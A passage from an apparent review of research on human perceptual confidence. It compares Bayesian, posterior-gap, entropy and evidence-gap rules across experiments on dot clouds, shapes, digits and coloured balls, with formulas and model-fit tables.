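In this model, σ_z may differ from the true noise, and the normal distribution only approximates the distribution of true strengths. Khalvati and colleagues argue that this incomplete knowledge, combined with correct inference, explains many of the mismatches between confidence and accuracy that other researchers had attributed to faulty reasoning. These mismatches include the hard-easy effect, the effect of stimulus variability, and the different results found when people rate their confidence while making a choice or afterwards.

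The argument is strongest when the model is least flexible, for example when parameters that describe the monkeys' accuracy also predict how often they take the sure bet. Even then, as Kiani and Shadlen accept, learned associations could explain the bets equally well.

### Noisy estimates of one's own noise

An observer who divides the reading by σ must first estimate σ, and the estimate may vary from trial to trial. In 2023, Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris proposed that confidence reflects a noisy estimate of how reliable the decision is. With a reading of 1 and a true noise of 1, the right confidence is 0.84. An observer who estimates the noise at 0.7 on that trial has a confidence of 0.92, and one who estimates it at 1.4 has a confidence of 0.76. The choice is the same in each case, so errors in estimating the noise make confidence a poorer guide to accuracy without making the observer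 less accurate.

The noise itself may also vary, and an observer who partly notices this has useful information. In *Confidence in perceptual estimates reveals that sensory noise is doubly stochastic*, Ranjan, Moon and Goris (2026) had people estimate the orientation of a stimulus and say whether they were confident in the estimate. Confident estimates had smaller errors, even among trials with the same contrast, duration and spread of orientations.

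A model with constant noise cannot produce this, because every reading is then equally precise, as in the odour task. Random variation in the observer's estimate of σ would not produce it either. Ranjan and colleagues therefore conclude that the amount of noise varies from trial to trial and that people have some knowledge of it.

This supports the Bayesian account in one respect, because it shows that people use finer information about their own uncertainty than most models allow. It does little to resolve the account's main problem. Xue and colleagues found that people consistently moved their boundaries too little when the task's difficulty changed, but random errors in the estimate of σ only scatter the ratings around the Bayesian answer.

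### Does added flexibility rescue the hypothesis?

Xue and colleagues split the Bayesian confidence hypothesis into three assumptions: people know the statistical structure of the task, they estimate the probability of being correct, and they calculate it correctly. Their results show that at least one of these is false. They suspect it is the second, because the evidence-strength model fits without extra assumptions. Someone could keep the second assumption by rejecting the first or third, but the theory might then again be able to fit any result.

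Their own task gives an example. Suppose people calculate the log odds as Bayes' rule requires but believe that every condition has the same sensitivity, D. Their log odds are then D|x| at every contrast, and their boundaries are at fixed readings. This Bayesian observer and the evidence-strength observer would respond identically on every trial, so no model comparison could distinguish them.

The false belief can still be tested by asking people how often they expect to be right in each condition. If they answer 60% for the hard one and 90% for the easy one, they don't believe that the conditions are equally hard, and the explanation fails. Xue and colleagues doubted the explanation even without this test, because people in two of their experiments had practised with feedback at each difficulty.

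Extra assumptions are acceptable if something other than the confidence ratings constrains them, as the monkeys' choices did in Khalvati and colleagues' study. Adler and Ma's results show that even a Bayesian model that allows for mistaken beliefs can fail when tested.

The time discount that Calder-Travis and colleagues found has not yet been tested in this way. They point out that their participants got no feedback on individual trials and so had little chance to correct a mistaken belief about how much the evidence varies. If the discount comes from such a belief, it should shrink as people practise with feedback on a task of constant difficulty. If it stayed the same after thousands of trials, it would look more like a fixed habit of distrusting slow decisions.

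## Choices among three or more options

In a choice between two options, the probabilities of the options sum to 1. An observer who gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.73 gives the rejected one 0.27, a gap of 0.46. The gap grows with the probability of being correct, so confidence based on either quantity would rank every trial in the same order, and researchers can't tell from ratings which one an observer uses.

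With three options, the probability that a choice is correct can stay the same while its lead over the runner-up changes. Suppose an observer's posterior probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on one trial, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on another. The best option ties with the runner-up on the first trial and is twice as probable as the runner-up on the second. The Bayesian confidence hypothesis still predicts equal confidence ratings, because the choice is equally likely to be correct on both trials.

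The observer might also respond to how widely the probability is spread over all the options. The usual measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally probable. It is 1 bit on the first trial and 1.5 bits on the second. An observer whose confidence rose as entropy fell would therefore be more confident on the first trial, while one who used the gap would be more confident on the second.

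### Three groups of people

Li and Ma compared these three rules in 2020. Participants saw three clouds of 375 dots, each cloud in its own colour, and a single black dot. They were asked to imagine the clouds as groups of people seen from above, each group wearing its own shirt colour, and the black dot as a person of unknown shirt colour who belonged to one of the groups. They chose a group, then rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The dots stayed on the screen until they had done both.

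The dots in each cloud followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2° of visual angle. In one layout, the clouds were centred at −3°, −2° and 3° along a horizontal line. Without any noise, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for that layout:

| Position of the black dot | Left group | Middle group | Right group | Gap between the best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3° | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
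| −2.5° | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| −2° | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0° | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.5° | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1° | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The highest posterior reaches its minimum at 0.5°, where all three groups are plausible. The gap between the two highest posteriors is zero there but grows quickly on both sides. Around the two neighbouring groups, the gap stays close to zero over a much wider stretch. Once noise blurs these values, the gap rule predicts the lowest confidence around the neighbouring groups, which is where Li and Ma found it.

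In the models for all three rules, the observer calculates the posterior and picks the most probable group. The models differ only in which number the observer then turns into a rating. Li and Ma fitted the boundaries between ratings separately for each person and allowed for random error in calculating the posterior. The random error mattered more than error in seeing the black dot, as one would expect with clear stimuli and unlimited time.

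| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Trials per person | 336 | 480 | 480 |
| Feedback | No | No | Yes |
| AIC lead of the gap over the top posterior | 391 | 541 | 100 |
| AIC lead of the gap over entropy | 1,937 | 1,631 | 1,113 |

The leads are totals over all the people in an experiment. The clouds lay in a row in experiments 1 and 3, and in two dimensions in experiment 2.

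In experiment 3, the computer drew each black dot from one of the clouds and told people after every trial which cloud it had used. People could therefore have learned how often they were right, but the gap rule still fitted best. Li and Ma attributed its smaller lead to the positions of the black dots, rather than to feedback moving people towards the top posterior. More of the dots lay far to the left or right, where all the rules predict high confidence, and in simulated data this alone made the models harder to distinguish.

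### What the gap might mean

These results contradict the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, because people gave different confidence ratings to choices with the same probability of being correct. The gap is still a difference between two posterior probabilities, so the results don't show that people rate their confidence without using probabilities. Li and Ma also tested rules that used the positions of the clouds and the black dot without calculating a posterior. None fitted better than the gap, although one fitted about as well in experiment 2.

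The value of a bet on being right depends only on the highest posterior, so it isn't obvious why anyone would want to know the gap between the top two. Li and Ma suggest that people may instead be reporting the probability that they made the best possible choice. People whose calculations are noisy cannot be sure that the option they judged most probable really is.

Rahnev, in *Confidence in the Real World*, gives an example with posteriors of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on one trial and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on another. Suppose each figure contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The option that looks best then has about a 76% chance of being the most probable on the first trial and an 87% chance on the second. An observer who reported this chance as confidence would be more confident on the second trial, even though the choice is more likely to be correct on the first.

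People may instead discard the least likely option early and judge their chances as if only two remained. In the same example, this gives 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, on the first trial and 0.40/0.70, or 0.57, on the second. Li and Ma could not distinguish this rule from the gap in their first two experiments, and the gap fit better by only 51 points in the third. A defender of the Bayesian hypothesis could readily accept the rule, because it correctly calculates the probability of being right under the mistaken assumption that the third option is impossible.

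To study how the brain represents confidence, Li and Ma recommend recording from neurons during choices among three or more options. The recordings could show whether neural activity follows the probability of being correct or the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

### Adding an option that nobody would choose

If confidence depends on either the top posterior or the gap between the top two, adding a clearly wrong option should not change it. Comay, Della Bella and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions* by asking people to pick the largest of two or three shapes. The third shape, when present, was so small that people almost never chose it. Adding it hardly changed accuracy, but confidence was higher for 72 of the 99 people analysed. The effect also appeared in two more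 experiments, with 18 and 33 people.

The rule that fitted best in the first experiment takes the posterior of the chosen option and subtracts the average posterior of the others. With n options and a top posterior of p, this is

p − (1 − p) / (n − 1)

For p = 0.8, the result is 0.6 with two options and 0.7 with three. When p is close to 1, an extra option makes almost no difference, which fits the finding that people's confidence rose mainly on hard trials. However, the rule fit only slightly better than the gap rule, with a log-likelihood 23 points better when summed over 99 people. It also predicts that each further hopeless option raises confidence a little more, but this did not happen in the second experiment, which included up to three of them.

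This rule cannot explain Li and Ma's results, because they always used three options, and when n is fixed, the formula ranks trials exactly as p does. When Comay and colleagues adapted the cloud task and put a third cloud far from the black dot, confidence did not change, whether viewing time was unlimited or one second. An illusion that makes a shape look larger next to small ones might explain the difference between the shape and cloud results, since it could occur with the shapes but not with the clouds. But Comay and colleagues point out that the illusion should have raised confidence most on easy trials, and confidence did not rise most on those trials.

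Zheng, Haddara and Rahnev (2025), in *Confidence increases with number of alternatives in a digit categorization task*, tested 200 people with two, four or eight possible digits. People were more confident when there were more options, even at equal performance. If they had reported their true probability of being correct, their confidence would have been the same at equal performance. The gap rule predicts the increase because the remaining probability is split among more options. If the top posterior is 0.6, the gap between the top two posteriors is 0.2 with two options and 0.47 with four, assuming the other three are equally likely.

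### Subtracting probabilities or evidence

Even if people compare the best option with the runner-up, they may be comparing something other than probabilities. Rahnev doubts that people could calculate a posterior for a question such as which country has Santiago as its capital, because most people can't list all the possible answers. They might instead judge the strength of the evidence for each answer that comes to mind. Doubling the likelihood of every option leaves the posteriors unchanged, but someone who used the likelihoods without normalizing them might become more confident.

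In three experiments, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2026), in *Probability versus Evidence*, asked people which of three to five coloured clouds had the most dots. Increasing the number of dots in every cloud by the same proportion made people more confident but no more accurate. Doubling clouds of 100, 80 and 60 dots, for example, gives clouds of 200, 160 and 120. If the error in people's estimates grows in proportion to the number of dots, both sets are equally hard and give the same posteriors on average, but the gap in the evidence doubles from 20 dots to 40.

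None of the models based on probabilities predicted this, whether they tied confidence to the top posterior, the gap between posteriors or entropy. The model that tied confidence to the gap between the two largest amounts of evidence fitted best in all three experiments. Its AIC was lower than those of the other five models by at least 61, 303 and 2,110, respectively.

A 2025 preprint by the same researchers, *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, had reached a similar conclusion. People judged which of three colours was the most common in a single cloud of mixed dots. One free parameter was enough to describe their internal evidence in up to 12 conditions, so the models of confidence had little flexibility to compensate for a poor account of the choices. The evidence gap explained confidence better than either the probability of being correct or the evidence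 for the chosen option alone.

Xue and colleagues therefore agree with Li and Ma that the runner-up matters, but they disagree about whether people subtract posteriors or evidence. The 2020 cloud task was a poor test of this because it varied the position of the black dot and had no equivalent of doubling the evidence for every option while keeping the posteriors the same.

Variance neglect could also explain why people are more confident with larger numbers, even if confidence is a posterior probability. A Bayesian observer who wrongly believed that estimates of 200 dots are as precise as estimates of 100 would show the same pattern. The experiments are evidence against the claim that people both know how noisy their estimates are and calculate correctly from that.

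### Eight handwritten digits

Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, used images for which the internal evidence cannot be specified in advance. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8, each shown for 0.3 seconds, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. To estimate the evidence, the researchers trained an artificial neural network on the same task. The network's connections vary at random, so it produces slightly different evidence for each digit every time it processes an image. It adds up this evidence until the total for one digit reaches a threshold.

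They then used the final totals to calculate confidence in seven ways and fitted each to people's ratings:

| Rule for confidence | Calculated from | Average AIC points behind the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best two | Evidence | 0 |
| Chosen option minus the average of the others | Posteriors | 12 |
| Gap between the best two | Posteriors | 16 |
| Entropy | Posteriors | 22 |
| Chosen option alone | Evidence | 59 |
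| Softmax, which rescales the evidence into shares that add up to 1 | Evidence | 70 |
| Chosen option alone (the Bayesian confidence hypothesis) | Posteriors | 81 |

The gap between posteriors again fitted much better than the top posterior, but the evidence gap fitted better still. Entropy, which fitted worst in all of Li and Ma's experiments, beat the top posterior by 58 points. Shekhar and colleagues say that no option was objectively correct on any trial of Li and Ma's 2020 task. That is true of the first two experiments, where the black dot did not come from any of the clouds, but not of the third.

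With eight options, the chosen option's posterior, p, minus the average of the others equals (8p − 1)/7, which always rises with p. Once the boundaries between ratings are fitted, this rule and the top posterior should therefore perform equally well, but the table puts them 69 points apart. The difference must come from how Shekhar and colleagues calculated or fitted the two rules. Until someone explains it, the 16-point difference between the evidence gap and the probability gap only weakly supports the idea that people use evidence instead of probabilities.

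The network is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Shekhar and colleagues matched it to people's average performance and could fit only the boundaries between ratings to each individual. Whichever rule it used, the network predicted higher confidence when people were told to be accurate than when they were told to be fast, but people's ratings hardly differed (3.33 and 3.31). On this comparison, the gap between posteriors came closer to the human ratings than the evidence gap did. People also showed the folded X, but the network produced it under all seven rules, so the pattern could not help distinguish between the rules.

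All these rules, except those that use only the evidence for the chosen option, require people to keep some information about the options they reject. *Decisions Are Based on Less Information Than Metacognitive Judgments in Multialternative Contexts* (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2025) shows that people do keep it. Participants looked for the largest of 4 or 12 shapes. After an error, they guessed again without seeing the shapes a second time, and did better than chance. The best model added noise to the evidence behind the second guess but not to the evidence behind the confidence rating, so confidence seems to draw on more information than the choice does.

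### Tasks in which confidence followed the posterior

Confidence can also look Bayesian when there are four options. In *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* (Yang, Bill and colleagues, 2021), 12 people watched three coloured dots move around a circle for four seconds. They judged whether the dots moved independently, all together, with two as a pair, or with a pair nested inside a shared motion. They reported low or high confidence with each answer, then learned whether they were right.

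A Bayesian model with a few allowances for human error predicted participants' choices well, including which kinds of motion they confused. It also predicted their confidence, as the share of high-confidence reports rose smoothly with the posterior log odds of the chosen answer.

Yang and colleagues did not test the gap as an alternative to the top posterior, and the two usually rise together. The task also gave people a reason to use the top posterior. A low-confidence answer earned one point if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. A high-confidence answer earned two points if it was right and lost one if it was wrong. If the probability of being right is c, high confidence earns 3c − 1 points on average and low confidence earns c, so high confidence is the better choice only if c is above 0.5. The gap is irrelevant to this decision, and people had 200 trials with feedback to learn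 this.

MacColl, Sewell and Redshaw (2024), in *Developing Irrational Confidence?*, compared the rules directly. They showed 97 children aged 6 to 9 and about 50 adults a box of 12 balls in up to four colours. Participants guessed the colour of the ball that would come out, then filled a cup on the screen to show how sure they were. With 6 red balls, for example, the chance of red is 0.5 whether the others are 5 blue and 1 green or 2 each of three colours. But the gap between the chances of the two most likely colours is 0.08 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

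The number of balls of the most common colour explained confidence best at all ages. For the children, it beat the gap by 57 AIC points and entropy by 118. Adding the gap to the model improved the fit by a further 10 points for adults, but not for children. An earlier report on the task, *Development of Metacognition in Multi-Choice Decision Making*, had found that the gap began to matter as children grew older. The measures were strongly correlated across the displays, so MacColl and colleagues urge caution about such small additional effects. Their task also can't distinguish probabilities from evidence, because every trial has 12 balls and the number of red balls is therefore always 12 times the probability of red.

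### Will I be right, or have I chosen well?

In the ball task, unlike the others, anyone who can count knows which colour is the best guess, and adults picked it on 97% of trials. The only uncertainty left was about the draw. That may explain why adults reported this uncertainty, filling the cup further when the chance of winning was higher. If people always reported how sure they were of having made the best choice, adults would have filled the cup almost to the top every time.

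In Li and Ma's task, people had to choose the most likely group, and even someone who judged distances perfectly could be wrong about the shirt. "How confident are you in your decision?" could then mean "How likely is it that the person belongs to this group?" or "How clearly does this group beat the next one?" If someone answered the second question, their ratings would follow the gap between the top two groups, but this would not show that they were unable to calculate the probability of being correct. The contrast between the two tasks fits this idea, but the tasks differ in many other ways, including whether people could see the probabilities.

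Misunderstanding the question is a less convincing explanation when one option is objectively correct. Comay and colleagues told people to report how sure they were that they had picked the correct option, and a useless third shape still raised their confidence. The explanation is also less convincing for the experiments with numbers of dots, where the best option is also the right answer. An experimenter could test how much the question matters in the cloud task by asking one group for the chance that their answer is right and another for the chance that no other answer was a better guess. The first group should give a higher rating for a black dot at −2.5° than for one at 0.5°, because the chance of being right is 0.49 at −2.5° and 0.40 at 0.5°.
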